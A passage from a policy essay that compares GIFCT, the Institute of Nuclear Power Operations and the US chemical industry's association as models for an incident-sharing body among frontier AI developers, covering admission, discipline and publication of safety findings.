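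Anthropic joined GIFCT in 2025. By September 2026 GIFCT's membership page also listed Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Five of the Frontier Model Forum's six members, all except OpenAI, have therefore agreed to belong to an industry body that includes dozens of smaller companies. GIFCT names 23 services that use the database or are preparing to, most of which host material posted by users. Anthropic is not among them, and may have joined mainly for the research and the contacts.

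### TikTok's two attempts to join

To join GIFCT, a company must publicly prohibit terrorist activity on its service, let users report material and appeal removals, and publish regular transparency reports. It must also commit to the UN's principles on business and human rights, be open to new technical tools, and support civil-society work against extremism. These criteria are demanding for a small company, but none requires an applicant to be large or technically advanced.

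Admission has not always depended only on meeting the published criteria. According to WIRED's 2024 investigation of GIFCT, TikTok's application failed in March 2023 when two of the four board members abstained. An abstention leaves no record of the member's reasons. The board then consisted of the four founders, so TikTok's competitors were deciding whether it could use a public-safety tool.

Several explanations are plausible. TikTok competes with Facebook, Instagram and YouTube for viewers of short videos, which gave at least two board members a commercial interest in the outcome. Many American politicians distrusted TikTok's Chinese parent company, ByteDance, and a board member might have worried about sharing information with it. Or the board might have had honest doubts about TikTok's moderation. With a written decision, outsiders could have seen which explanation was right, and TikTok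 would have known what to fix.

TikTok did have an extremism problem. In July 2024 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches extremism, described a network of pro-Nazi accounts on TikTok whose posts had drawn millions of views. Membership might not have prevented this, since hashes catch only copies of material already identified. But the exclusion kept TikTok from using a large collection of known material and GIFCT's members from using whatever TikTok's moderators had found.

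WIRED also reported that GIFCT had refused to admit Pornhub's parent company. GIFCT's members may well have disliked the association. However, somebody can upload footage of a massacre to a pornography site as easily as to any other video site, and it would harm the people in it just as much. Admitting only respectable companies protects a host's reputation but makes it somewhat less effective at its purpose.

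TikTok joined in 2025. In a 2026 interview with the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, GIFCT's executive director, Naureen Chowdhury Fink, said that TikTok had worked closely with GIFCT's staff until it met all the criteria, and that it had taken part in many projects and events while still a candidate. Fink did not say which criteria, if any, TikTok had failed to meet in 2023.

In 2025 GIFCT launched a free programme that helps applicants write policies and transparency reports and alerts them to terrorist material on their services. Three companies in the programme published their first transparency reports that year, and six made public commitments to human rights. The entry criteria therefore improved applicants' conduct as well as screening them. The Frontier Model Forum could do the same for developers with weak safety practices.

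GIFCT also introduced compulsory dues in 2025. Its membership still grew, from 39 at the end of that year to 44 in November 2026, whereas MS-ISAC lost most of its members after it began charging. Companies can usually find money more easily than towns can, and GIFCT's members had already put some effort into qualifying. GIFCT does not disclose its fees in its annual report, so it is hard to say whether they would deter a website run by volunteers.

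GIFCT does better than the Frontier Model Forum on the admission test but still passes only in part. Applicants can get warnings before they join, and GIFCT funds research that anyone can read. But non-members cannot use the database, and the board still takes part in confirming new members. Nothing in the published procedure stops the companies on the board from rejecting a competitor that meets every criterion.

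### X and its seat on the board

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and later renamed it X. He dismissed much of its moderation staff and let banned extremists return. X kept the board seat it held as a founding member of the Forum, even though the Forum expected applicants to prove they moderated terrorist material properly.

The dispute became public in August 2024, when The Sunday Times reported, according to Khaleej Times, that GIFCT members thought X's membership and board seat were undermining the group's credibility. Researchers at the Community Security Trust, a British charity that combats antisemitism, had found propaganda videos from Hamas, Hezbollah and Palestinian Islamic Jihad on X in ten minutes. The Sunday Times also reported that X was not paying its full contribution. Neither X nor GIFCT immediately responded to requests for comment.

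The claim about money is significant, but the report gave no amount and did not explain whether X had refused to pay, paid late or disputed what it owed. GIFCT had no compulsory dues at the time, so X may not have broken any binding rule. If the claim is correct, a founder kept its vote while leaving others to cover part of its share.

WIRED reported that the other founders refused to expel X, which left the board in 2024. X ended its membership the following year. GIFCT said X wanted "to focus on its internal trust and safety efforts". Fink told CTC that X had chosen to leave, thanked it for its contributions and looked forward to working with it again. Fink's remarks do not address the complaint that X had cut the staff who did this work.

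GIFCT had some reason to keep X as a member. X was a large platform on which terrorist material was easy to find, so X and the other members could benefit from each other's hashes. Expulsion would have ended that exchange and might have made X's moderation worse. X's eventual departure also ended the exchange and carried the same risk to its moderation, since only members can use the database.

But the founders could also have suspended X's vote, set a deadline for improving its moderation, or published a finding that it no longer met the standard for new members. There is no public sign that they did any of these. X appears to have left voluntarily, so GIFCT fails the discipline test in the clearest available case.

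The founders may have held back from expelling X to avoid setting a precedent, because a board that expelled one founder for weak moderation could later be asked to judge the others. Fear of losing X's money is not a very convincing explanation. In 2025, the year X left, GIFCT received $3.76 million in contributions and spent $3.24 million, and Meta, Microsoft and Google could easily have covered X's share.

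The Frontier Model Forum's members could face the same choice if one of them dismissed its safety staff or stopped letting safety reviews delay a release. The forum has only six members, so they would have even more to lose by acting.

### What outsiders can check

GIFCT publishes more about its work than the Frontier Model Forum does. Its annual report includes the size and composition of the database, the criteria for adding material, a list of activations, and a breakdown of spending. About three-quarters of the material labelled by behaviour falls under the glorification of terrorist acts, and 16% under graphic violence. The report also shows that companies had given feedback on only about 2% of the hashes, though the great majority of that feedback agreed with the original label.

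The figures do not show whether the hashed material was classified correctly. A video of an attack might come from a terrorist group, a journalist, or someone collecting evidence of a war crime, and deciding whether it glorifies the violence takes judgement. GIFCT does not report how many matches led to removals, how many of those removals were mistaken, or which companies contributed the disputed material.

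Fifteen human-rights groups, including Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the Syrian Archive, raised this problem in a letter to the founding companies in 2020, when GIFCT was setting up its advisory committee. The Association for Progressive Communications (APC) published the letter. The groups objected that outsiders knew little about what the database represented and could not check whether it was suppressing lawful speech or destroying evidence. They expected that small companies without enough reviewers would remove matches automatically, despite GIFCT's rules about independent decisions.

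The groups asked for an outside audit of the material behind the hashes. They declined to join the committee, fearing that they would be "window-dressing" and that governments on the committee would use it to press companies to remove lawful speech. GIFCT met one of their requests by commissioning a human-rights assessment, published in 2021. GIFCT's 2025 report describes feedback from members and periodic reviews by the companies that added the hashes, but no outside audit of the material.

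Such an audit would be difficult because a hash cannot be turned back into a video, and the company that supplied it may have had to delete the original under privacy law. The groups suggested that GIFCT or its members keep an up-to-date collection of the material for auditors. That would mean storing a large archive of violent propaganda, which could do harm if it leaked. A small random sample, stored securely for a limited time, would be more practical and would still let auditors estimate the error rate.

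An AI host could avoid part of this problem by planning for audits from the start. It could require companies to preserve the prompts, outputs and logs behind each alert for a fixed period, and let an outside reviewer examine a sample. Without these records, the host could do little to fulfill later promises of transparency.

GIFCT's research programme is the best evidence that its members tolerate unwelcome findings. The Global Network on Extremism and Technology, based at King's College London, received about $392,000 from GIFCT in 2025 and published 120 short studies. In 65 of them, researchers described extremists' attempts to exploit GIFCT members, 18 in all. Some of those members presumably did not welcome the attention. But the studies are mainly about what extremists do, which is easier for a company to accept than an inquiry into why its own moderators failed.

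Fink answered criticism of GIFCT's secrecy by pointing to its regular consultations and to the annual report, "where all our work is published". Yet the report covers X's departure in two polite sentences and mentions neither the alleged missing payments nor the dispute over the board seat. GIFCT partly meets the publication test through its statistics and the research it funds, but it has not shown that its staff can publish a critical finding about a member that sits on the board.

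### Elected directors and unelected founders

The 2021 human-rights assessment and the advisory committee both recommended expanding the board beyond the founders. In 2024, the board changed its rules to allow up to two more directors, whom the members elect each year. GIFCT (2025) announced the first winners, Discord and Twitch, in December 2025, more than four years after the assessment.

| Board member in 2026 | How it holds its seat | Connection to the Frontier Model Forum |
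|---|---|---|
| Meta | Permanently, as a founder | Member |
| Microsoft | Permanently, as a founder | Member |
| YouTube | Permanently, as a founder | Google, its owner, is a member |
| Discord | By annual election | None |
| Twitch | By annual election | Amazon, its owner, is a member |

The elections give ordinary members a say they did not have when the founders considered TikTok's application. An elected director can object in meetings, demand reasons, and report back to the companies that voted for it. But the founders still hold three of the five seats and do not have to stand for election. Four of the five board members also belong to corporate groups in the Frontier Model Forum, so the change has done less to bring in outsiders than it first appears.

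A further reform could matter more. In November 2026 GIFCT said it was opening another elected seat, and voting was still under way. If the board fills it and every seat carries one vote, the founders will go from a majority to half the votes. Smaller companies would still need to stay united to get their way against the founders, who also have decades of combined experience in moderation.

The companies on GIFCT's board have to hear the advisory committee's advice but do not have to follow it. Under GIFCT's *IAC Terms of Reference* (2026), at least 60% of the committee's members must come from outside government, and its chair cannot work for a member company or a government. The committee receives summaries of board minutes, writes an annual report and can make recommendations at any time. The board must respond formally. The committee's chair attends the board as a non-voting member.

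The committee also depends on the organisation it advises. GIFCT pays the committee's chair and employs its secretariat, and the board endorses the chair and new members. The committee can expel a member by a two-thirds vote for conduct that damages GIFCT's reputation. That rule could be used against disgraceful behaviour, but it could also discourage advisers from criticising GIFCT in public. However, the terms discourage advisers from seeking money from GIFCT and allow the committee to record disagreements.

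The committee has publicly addressed a sensitive subject at least once, when its 2023 report expressed concern about "significant reductions in online trust and safety capabilities for certain platforms". The committee did not name X, but the Sunday Times took this as a reference to it. The Frontier Model Forum apparently never appointed outside advisers who could give a similar public warning. But X stayed on GIFCT's board, and the other founders did not have to explain why.

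GIFCT is now changing its advisory body too, toward what it calls a "more flexible, integrated, and expertise-driven model". Advisers may have more influence on GIFCT's work if they meet staff and companies more often. But control over decisions would change only if GIFCT gave independent people a vote on admissions and discipline, or at least the right to publish objections before the board decides.

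## The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

GIFCT's founders kept X on their board without publicly asking whether it still met their standards. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American utilities founded and fund, was much harder on one of its members. On 11 January 1988, INPO's president, Zack Pate, told a committee of Philadelphia Electric's board that the company's senior managers were responsible for serious failures at its Peach Bottom nuclear plant. Eight weeks later, the company's president had resigned and its chief executive was about to retire.

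This makes INPO the strongest candidate for a member-funded body that has disciplined a member. But the federal regulator had shut down Peach Bottom more than nine months before Pate wrote, so INPO may deserve only part of the credit.

### Why utilities accepted discipline

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission called for strict government standards and told the industry to set and police its own as well. Utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December, according to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which later studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies. Membership was voluntary, but Selby, the head of a Michigan utility, said in a 1979 talk, *The Electric Industry's Response to Current Events*, that the industry expected to make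 membership a condition of new insurance cover.

The accident had hurt companies that had nothing to do with it. Wallace (2011), in *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)*, counted 100 planned plants that utilities cancelled afterwards. Walter McCarthy, who ran Detroit Edison, told other utility chiefs that "each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee". Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the first in-depth account of INPO, used the phrase to explain why self-regulation worked. Because an accident at one plant threatened every plant, careful utilities had a financial reason to want unsafe practices elsewhere corrected.

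*A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012) adds that the threat was credible because the country could get its electricity from other sources. Banks had less to fear from each other's mistakes because people regard finance as essential and governments are unlikely to abolish it after a crisis.

INPO's founders first considered appointing directors from outside the industry, but dropped the idea because utilities might not have accepted such a board's authority. Some members challenged INPO during its first five years even though its board was made up of industry executives. According to Wallace, senior executives reviewed the dispute and gave INPO more authority.

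### Inspections, grades and insurance

INPO bases each member's dues on its number of plant sites and reactors. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) gives a budget of $81.6 million, most of it from the dues of 27 members. That is an average of up to $3 million each, as much as the Frontier Model Forum's operating revenue in its 2025 financial year. Twelve chief executives and two company presidents sat on INPO's board at the time. The Forum's directors are mostly policy executives, who would find it harder to commit their companies to an expensive repair.

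As of 2010, INPO inspected each site every two years with a team of about 20. Roughly a third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and a third were employees of other utilities who joined for that one inspection. The team studied the plant's data for two weeks and then spent two weeks on site. At Peach Bottom in 1985, for example, inspectors watched shift handovers and found a control room supervisor who believed a pump was out of service when it was running.

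INPO grades each plant from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president shows the grades to all the chief executives in a private session. One chief executive, whom Taylor and Wolak quote from Rees's book, said "it kind of hits you right between the eyeballs" and called the method "management by embarrassment". The head of a company whose plant got a 4 has to explain the grade to the others on the spot. Michael Morris, who chaired American Electric Power, told Claims Journal in 2010 that when INPO's chief executive calls, "you call him back immediately".

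If embarrassment fails, INPO's president can go to the member's chief executive and then to its board, and as a last step can suspend its membership. INPO said in 2007 that it had never needed to suspend a member, and that suspension would limit a utility's ability to get insurance.

The insurer is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual company that covers plant owners for damage, decontamination and interruptions to their supply of power. NEIL's staff may read the grades at INPO's office, and it charges lower premiums for sites with top grades, though the oil spill commission gives no figures for the discount. A utility that left INPO would have to tell NEIL and show how it would arrange equivalent oversight. No utility had left by 2010, and the commission thought that if one did, NEIL's board would soon discuss withdrawing its cover. The threat of losing cover is probably a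 stronger incentive than the discount, and schemes that relied on persuasion, such as the chemical industry's early programme, lacked it.

INPO also hosts incident sharing for its members, who must send it detailed and timely accounts of what goes wrong. Its staff look for trends, write reports with recommendations, and post lessons on a private website without naming the plant. Gallier (2026), in *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*, an interview with an INPO executive, adds that every station now reports the same data, so a plant can compare itself with the rest of the industry. Between 2020 and 2030, INPO aims to halve the number of events that could be precursors to something more serious, and Place said the industry had beaten its target every year.

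American plants have improved. In the early 1980s a typical plant produced 63% of the electricity it could have produced running constantly at full power, and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median plant produced over 91%, and most plants had no automatic shutdowns in a year. INPO probably helped, but Taylor and Wolak also credit changes at the regulator, mergers that put plants under more experienced operators, and pricing rules that rewarded reliable output.

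### The warnings about Peach Bottom

Much of INPO's correspondence about Peach Bottom is public because Austin (1988), Philadelphia Electric's president, sent it to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator. The file contains Pate's letter of 11 January 1988 and many earlier documents that Pate had attached as evidence. Together with the NRC's own notices, they give this sequence:

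| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 1984 | INPO finds declining performance and tells the company's top two executives |
| January 1986 | INPO gives the plant its lowest grade, 5 |
| April 1986 | Pate meets the top two executives privately |
| June 1986 | The NRC criticises the company's management in a report of its own |
| November 1986 | INPO reports some improvement and raises the grade to 4 |
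| 24 March 1987 | The NRC hears that operators have been sleeping on duty |
| 31 March 1987 | The NRC orders the plant to shut down |
| 28 August 1987 | Pate briefs a committee of the company's board |
| September 1987 | INPO inspects again and returns the grade to 5 |
| 11 January 1988 | Pate writes to the chairman of the committee |
| 29 January 1988 | Austin forwards the letter to the NRC |
| 3 February 1988 | Austin resigns |
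| 7 March 1988 | The company announces that its chief executive, James Everett, will retire |

INPO's criticism was specific from the start. After the December 1984 inspection, it told the company that managers were unwilling to confront poor work and believed head office might overrule them if they did. A year later, its inspectors recorded 431 deficiencies, 141 of them about how people did their jobs. INPO had inspected 44 other plants since the previous visit and put only three of them in the lowest category.

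The company's managers responded by looking for errors in the inspection. At a meeting on 7 January 1986 they successfully disputed four or five items, and the discussion then centred on those. Pate wrote to Everett that the managers were using their expertise "to defend the status quo", and that Peach Bottom would still have more deficiencies than most plants even if INPO dropped a fifth of the list. Everett replied that Pate had misread the meeting, that the company had disputed some findings to help INPO improve its inspections, and that it had already drafted an extensive programme of improvements.

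In March 1986 the plant's operators mishandled the control rods, which regulate the nuclear reaction. Similar errors had already happened at other plants, but Philadelphia Electric had not trained its operators to avoid them. Pate raised this at the private meeting in April. The episode is relevant to an incident-sharing host because a warning does little good if the recipient doesn't act on it. INPO at least had inspectors who could check whether members had acted on such lessons.

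### Who closed the plant

The NRC's documents do not support the oil spill commission's statement that INPO's concerns prompted the NRC to order the shutdown. According to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987), its regional office received information on 24 March 1987 that control room operators had been seen sleeping on duty. The NRC made initial checks and issued the order a week later. Stello (1988) gave the NRC's commissioners the same explanation in *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company*.

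The information came from General Electric engineers. Philadelphia Electric had hired six of them in late 1986, one for each shift, to make its operators more professional. According to Pate's letter, they told the company's managers what they had seen and went to the NRC when nothing changed.

INPO's warnings may have made the NRC more willing to believe the engineers, but the NRC had its own reasons to distrust the plant's managers. An NRC report from June 1986 had described sloppy work and complacency, and the NRC's chairman had met Everett privately that November.

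INPO's inspectors had also missed the worst of the problem. They had noticed poor supervision and staff reading unauthorised material, but the NRC found that operators had periodically slept or been inattentive for at least five months before the order, since about the end of October 1986. INPO had inspected the plant that month and raised its grade in November. Operators can stay alert during a two-week inspection, so an AI host that relied on scheduled visits might be similarly misled.

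The oil spill commission writes that INPO's lowest grade, a 5, triggers a shutdown, but Peach Bottom received one in January 1986 and was still operating 14 months later. Until the NRC acted, Philadelphia Electric could argue with INPO and keep the plant running.

### What INPO added after the shutdown

The company was losing money while the plant was closed, and it needed the NRC's permission to restart. INPO formed a panel of five industry advisers at Everett's request in April 1987, but the company submitted its recovery plan to the NRC in August without properly consulting them. The plan put most of the blame on the operators. The panel, INPO and the NRC all thought that head office was responsible too, and the NRC's commissioners made this clear at a public meeting in September.

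The company had interviewed its staff about the sleeping, but in December 1987 it refused to let INPO see the records. Pate telephoned the chief operating officer and insisted that INPO had "an inherent right to know the relevant facts". The company gave in, and on 10 December an INPO manager went through a pile of papers about seven inches thick. Witnesses had described a time when everyone in the control room was asleep. They also described video games, paper-ball fights and operators laughing as they threw an inspector out of the room. The company's managers had not told INPO that the problems were so widespread.

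In a letter a month later, Pate called the operators' behaviour "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" but directed most of the criticism at head office. The company had removed the plant manager, shift supervisors and operators from their jobs, while nobody at head office appeared to have been held to account. Pate warned that operators across the country would conclude that the company had scapegoated their colleagues. Pate wrote that neither moving the same managers into new posts nor hiring one outsider to lead them would help.

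Pate sent copies for every member of the company's board. He also asked the company to show the letter to NEIL, to the other utilities that owned part of Peach Bottom, and to the NRC's most senior officials. In his covering note to the NRC, Austin accepted full responsibility on behalf of top management but maintained that the letter raised "no new substantive issues". Three Mile Island Alert, a watchdog group, says Austin resigned five days later and links his resignation to the publication of INPO's criticism.

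In mid-February a neighbouring utility lent the company an experienced executive, Corbin McNeill, to run its nuclear operations (NRC, *Philadelphia Electric Co. Realignment of Nuclear Management*, 1988). On 7 March the company announced McNeill's permanent appointment, Everett's retirement and the choice of a new president (NRC, *Philadelphia Electric Company (PECO) Nuclear Management Update*, 1988). The NRC also imposed its largest fine ever on a utility (NRC, 1988). The NRC allowed the plant to restart in April 1989.

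The timing suggests that Pate's letter helped force out Austin and Everett, but they were also under other pressure. The plant had been shut for ten months, and on 26 January Pennsylvania's governor had petitioned the NRC for public hearings on the company's management. The NRC had already rejected the company's account of who was to blame. INPO added a detailed case against head office, which it made directly to the directors who could replace the managers there. The letter probably had more influence on who left the company than on whether the plant closed.

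INPO therefore comes much closer to passing the discipline test than the Frontier Model Forum, FS-ISAC or GIFCT. It obtained evidence that a member wanted to withhold, made an adverse finding and reported it to people above the executives concerned. But Philadelphia Electric was not a dominant funder. It had two nuclear plants, Peach Bottom and Limerick, of the more than 40 that INPO was then inspecting, so it probably paid only a few per cent of the dues.

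The industry has since become more concentrated. Philadelphia Electric merged into Exelon in 2000, and by 2012 Exelon's ten plants produced about a fifth of American nuclear power. Taylor and Wolak write that INPO has pressed owners several times to close a plant, delay a restart or change their managers, but Peach Bottom is the only case they describe. It is unclear whether INPO would confront a member as large as Exelon in the same way.

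### Confidential reports

INPO originally sent its inspection reports to the whole industry to shame poor performers. Rees read dozens of them and found that the inspectors were "pulling their punches", because utility chiefs were nervous about how such documents might affect them. INPO then began sending each report only to the plant's owner. James Ellis, a later head of INPO, said this had made discussions more candid. The Peach Bottom correspondence supports his claim, since INPO probably would not have sent such blunt letters to every utility in the country.

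Members may not share the reports with outsiders, and they avoid using INPO's documents in lawsuits. As a result, people living near Peach Bottom could not know in January 1986 that INPO had given the plant its lowest grade. Two years of private criticism did not change the company's management, but its president resigned within days after the letter reached the NRC. This is only one case, but it suggests that secrecy can protect the managers who most need outside pressure.

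The NRC sees more than the public does. INPO gives it general information about trends and encourages plants to let NRC officials read their reports on site. If INPO finds a fault that federal rules require a plant to report, it tells the plant's managers first and must make sure somebody reports it. According to the oil spill commission, INPO also notifies the NRC of serious problems at particular plants. Frontier AI developers could adopt a similar arrangement, in which the host would keep most material private but still tell officials about serious dangers.

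Confidentiality is easier to defend when the regulator itself inspects plants thoroughly. The NRC now plans fewer inspections, and its chair, Ho Nieh, has justified this partly by the industry's strong safety culture, according to *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026). Nieh said that INPO's process was far more intrusive than anything the NRC does. That may be true, but with fewer NRC inspections the public would rely more on INPO reports it cannot read. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has criticised both INPO and the NRC for not inspecting rigorously enough, and has asked whether INPO can be impartial while the industry pays for it.

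INPO does not meet the publication test. Pate marked the January 1988 letter private and confidential, and asked the company to give it to the NRC instead of sending it there himself. The request was bold by the standards of industry bodies, but it relied on the company to hand over evidence against itself.

### Start-ups that have not joined

Every US utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO. Companies that design or supply reactors can take part through a separate programme, which had 11 reactor vendors in April 2026. But only one of the nine companies in a Department of Energy pilot for advanced reactors, Natura Resources, had joined. The pilot's schedule was tight, with a target of sustaining nuclear reactions by 4 July 2026.

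Camacho asked the companies why. Aalo Atomics said it was "too early" to commit fully before it knew how the NRC would oversee very small reactors, and that adapting INPO's methods to them needed careful thought. It intended to use INPO's best practices in the meantime. Oklo hoped to join within the year, while Deep Fission and Last Energy said only that they might join. Four others did not answer or did not say what they planned.

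Scott Morris, a consultant who used to work at the NRC, suggested a commercial reason, which is that start-ups have not seen INPO make plants more reliable and so tend to regard it as more red tape. Some also worry about protecting their designs. Jeff Place, INPO's executive vice president for industry strategy, told Gallier that there was "a lot of intellectual property to consider" and that INPO was negotiating confidentiality agreements with some developers.

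Place replied that an accident at any plant would damage the whole industry, including the start-ups. He also argued that INPO saves its members money, since recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. INPO had signed confidentiality agreements with seven more companies and begun talking to another five. It had also invited newcomers onto a committee that can influence how INPO adapts its methods.

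The start-ups' hesitation to join INPO is less worrying because many of them have designs but no reactor, and INPO mainly inspects running plants. Insurers consult INPO's practices when deciding whether to cover a reactor, so they may also push the start-ups to join later. The danger is that an inexperienced company will start its first reactor before it joins. The Department of Energy can authorise reactors in the pilot, and Place conceded that INPO had not settled what its role there would be.

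INPO passes the admission test for companies willing to join. It has tried to attract reactor start-ups, whereas the Frontier Model Forum sets entry criteria that most small developers cannot meet. However, INPO keeps its lessons on a members' website and appears to have published no procedure for warning reactor companies that do not join.

### What frontier AI shares with nuclear power

Frontier AI developers share a reputation to some extent, because politicians who want stricter laws do not usually distinguish between labs. But after the Hugging Face break-in, California sued only OpenAI. A developer may even gain customers when a competitor has an embarrassing incident, and many businesses would now struggle to give up AI altogether. In this respect AI looks more like banking than nuclear power, and its companies have less reason to discipline one another than nuclear operators do.

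Frontier AI also lacks a regulator like the NRC. Philadelphia Electric needed a licence to operate and could not restart Peach Bottom until the NRC agreed. California had to ask a court to make OpenAI change its conduct. If the Frontier Model Forum wrote a letter like Pate's, the developer could keep its models running while it argued, as Philadelphia Electric did in 1986.

The Forum also appears to have no equivalent of NEIL. An insurer could give developers a reason to stay in a host and act on its findings, but only if they could not easily do without its coverage. A utility with a few reactors may be unable to bear the cost of an accident alone. The largest AI companies, however, could pay for many incidents themselves, so higher premiums would matter more to smaller developers.

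Competition would make INPO's use of inspectors from other utilities especially hard to copy in AI. When INPO began, most utilities sold power at regulated prices, so they risked little by letting another utility's engineers inspect their plants. A Google employee inspecting Anthropic would learn a great deal about its unreleased models. An AI host would probably need permanent inspectors who agreed not to work for a developer for some time after leaving, and it would have to pay them well. INPO matches industry salaries to attract people with enough expertise.

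Many nuclear plants now sell power in competitive markets, and their owners still share safety information through INPO while keeping cost and marketing data to themselves. But Taylor and Wolak warn that competition can tempt an owner to keep an unsafe plant running. A nuclear plant spends about $15 to produce a megawatt-hour, which sold for as much as $3,000 in Texas during shortages in the summer of 2011. An AI developer faces a comparable temptation when a safety problem would delay a model and a rival is about to release its own.

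INPO's two-year inspection cycle would also be too slow for AI, where a developer may replace a model within months. A host could inspect things that change less often, such as how a company handles alerts, who can stop a test and whether staff act on warnings from other developers. Inspectors reviewing these practices at OpenAI in June 2026 might have asked why the people on call let a test continue after an alert.

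The Forum's members could adopt one of INPO's practices without waiting for a regulator or an insurer. They could agree that if a company ignores a serious warning, the Forum's staff will take the warning to that company's board. The board might also ignore it, but its members could not later claim they were unaware of it.

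## The US chemical industry's association, from vinyl chloride to Responsible Care

INPO kept its criticism of Peach Bottom private for years, but the nuclear regulator could find problems through its own inspectors. Federal health officials were less able to find problems on their own when they met chemical companies on 17 July 1973 to discuss vinyl chloride, the gas used to make PVC plastic. The industry had known for eight months that the gas caused cancer in laboratory animals at half the concentration the law allowed in factories. Its representatives did not mention this finding, which American companies had obtained by promising to keep it secret.

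The companies belonged to the Manufacturing Chemists' Association, which a handful of sulphuric acid producers founded in 1872. It later became the Chemical Manufacturers Association and is now the American Chemistry Council. Its main job was to protect members from regulation that would harm them, but it also passed confidential health findings among competitors, much as an incident-sharing host would.

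### What the companies told one another

The sharing began with acroosteolysis, a rare and very painful disease in which bone wastes away. In 1964 John Creech, a doctor who examined workers for the manufacturer B.F. Goodrich, found it in four of them. According to *Vinyl chloride*, a history by Soffritti, Sass and colleagues based largely on internal industry documents, Goodrich asked a doctor at another of its plants to look for cases "as quietly as possible". In June 1966 medical staff from European and American companies met privately and learned that the disease affected 1% of PVC plant workers and 6% of those who cleaned the vats.

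This sharing was useful because the pooled figures pointed to the most dangerous job. A doctor at one plant might have taken a few sore hands for coincidence. But Goodrich asked the other companies to use discretion about making the problem public, and the vat cleaners did not learn what the doctors knew.

The association then paid the University of Michigan to study the disease. In early 1969, the researchers reported in confidence that workers might not be safe at 500 parts per million (ppm), the limit the association had in effect set in 1954. They recommended enough ventilation to keep the gas below 50 ppm. The association's Occupational Health Committee voted seven to three to reject the report as written. It accepted a version that described the cause of the disease as unknown and treated 50 ppm only as a sign of adequate ventilation. The researchers' 1971 article left out their doubts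 about the 500 ppm limit.

The association failed the publication test when a committee voted to weaken a safety finding, and the failure is unusually well documented. The three dissenting votes show that the members disagreed.

### The 1972 agreement

In 1970 an Italian doctor, P.L. Viola, told a cancer congress in Houston that rats had developed tumours after breathing very high concentrations of vinyl chloride. European producers then helped fund a much larger series of experiments by Cesare Maltoni, a cancer researcher in Bologna. Maltoni found tumours at concentrations that workers could legally breathe.

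| Concentration of vinyl chloride | Significance |
|---|---|
| 30,000 ppm | Viola's rats developed tumours |
| 500 ppm | The legal limit in US workplaces until 1974 |
| 250 ppm | Maltoni's animals developed cancers of the liver and kidneys |
| 50 ppm | Dow Chemical's toxicologists recommended this limit in 1961 |
| 1 ppm | The US limit set later in 1974 |

The American companies wanted Maltoni's results, and the European sponsors would share them only in confidence. A document dated 30 October 1972, which PBS quoted, contains a pledge that each company would hold the information "strictly in confidence within our company" until it was formally notified that the European sponsors had consented to its release. On 14 November the companies met at the association's headquarters in Washington. Before describing the research, an executive of the British company ICI insisted that everyone clear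 the tables of paper so that nobody could take notes.

In January 1973 the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the federal agency for research on workplace health, formally requested information on the hazards of vinyl chloride. Soffritti and colleagues write that compliance was mandatory. At the July meeting the association, Dow, Union Carbide and Ethyl told NIOSH about Viola's tumours at 30,000 ppm but not about Maltoni's at 250 ppm. This was arguably worse than saying nothing, because Viola's dose was 60 times the legal limit and officials could have concluded from it that workers had a wide margin of safety.

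Three days later the association's secretary-treasurer, George Best, sent the companies notes of the meeting with a confidential letter. Best (1973) wrote in *Vinyl Chloride Research Program* that the presentation was "well received and appreciated" and that NIOSH would welcome further news from time to time. The letter gives only the association's impression of the meeting, but it suggests that the officials had not realised anything was missing.

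Maltoni had presented early results at a conference in Bologna in April 1973, but regulators do not seem to have noticed, and the American companies still considered themselves bound by the agreement. The secrecy ended only after workers had died. On 22 January 1974 Goodrich told the government, and the next day the public, that it was investigating the deaths of three men at its plant in Louisville, Kentucky. They had died of angiosarcoma of the liver, a rare cancer with only about two dozen cases a year in the United States. Creech had actually found four such deaths at the plant since 1968.

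The government acted quickly once it knew. The federal workplace-safety regulator heard Maltoni testify in February, cut the limit to 50 ppm in April and lowered it to 1 ppm later that year. The plastics industry challenged the 1 ppm limit in court and lost. It had predicted costs of up to $90 billion, but a later analysis estimated them at $278 million.

It is hard to say how many lives an earlier warning would have saved. Doctors reported 103 cases of liver angiosarcoma among exposed workers in various countries between 1974 and 1983, but the cancer takes years to develop, so much of the harm was done before the 1972 agreement. Workers still breathed the gas for another 14 months after the agreement, unaware of what their employers knew.

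### Deliberate concealment?

The fullest account of these events is *Deceit and Denial* (2002), by the historians Gerald Markowitz and David Rosner. Their evidence came from a lawsuit in which a Louisiana lawyer, representing the widow of a chemical worker, sued 30 companies and the association and obtained hundreds of thousands of pages of documents. *The Trials and Tribulations of Two Historians* (Rosner and Markowitz, 2009) explains that the plaintiff's lawyers asked the two historians to find out what the documents contained.

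They concluded that the industry had deliberately hidden the danger. Markowitz told PBS that the industry wanted to keep the story "as quiet as possible for as long as possible". A 1973 document from the association's files supports this reading. According to The Nation's *Cancer, Chemicals and History*, its author worried that a legal memo about withholding the cancer findings could look like "evidence of an illegal conspiracy by industry" unless the companies told the public or at least the government.

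Philip Scranton, a business historian at Rutgers University, attacked the book in a 41-page report for chemical companies. A former chemical worker with liver cancer was suing several of them in Mississippi, and Markowitz was to testify for the worker. Scranton accused Markowitz and Rosner of selective quotation, inadequate documentation and one-sided advocacy. He objected that they wrote about "the industry" when individual companies had made the decisions. He also argued that they had compromised the book's peer review because they had suggested possible reviewers and knew who the reviewers were.

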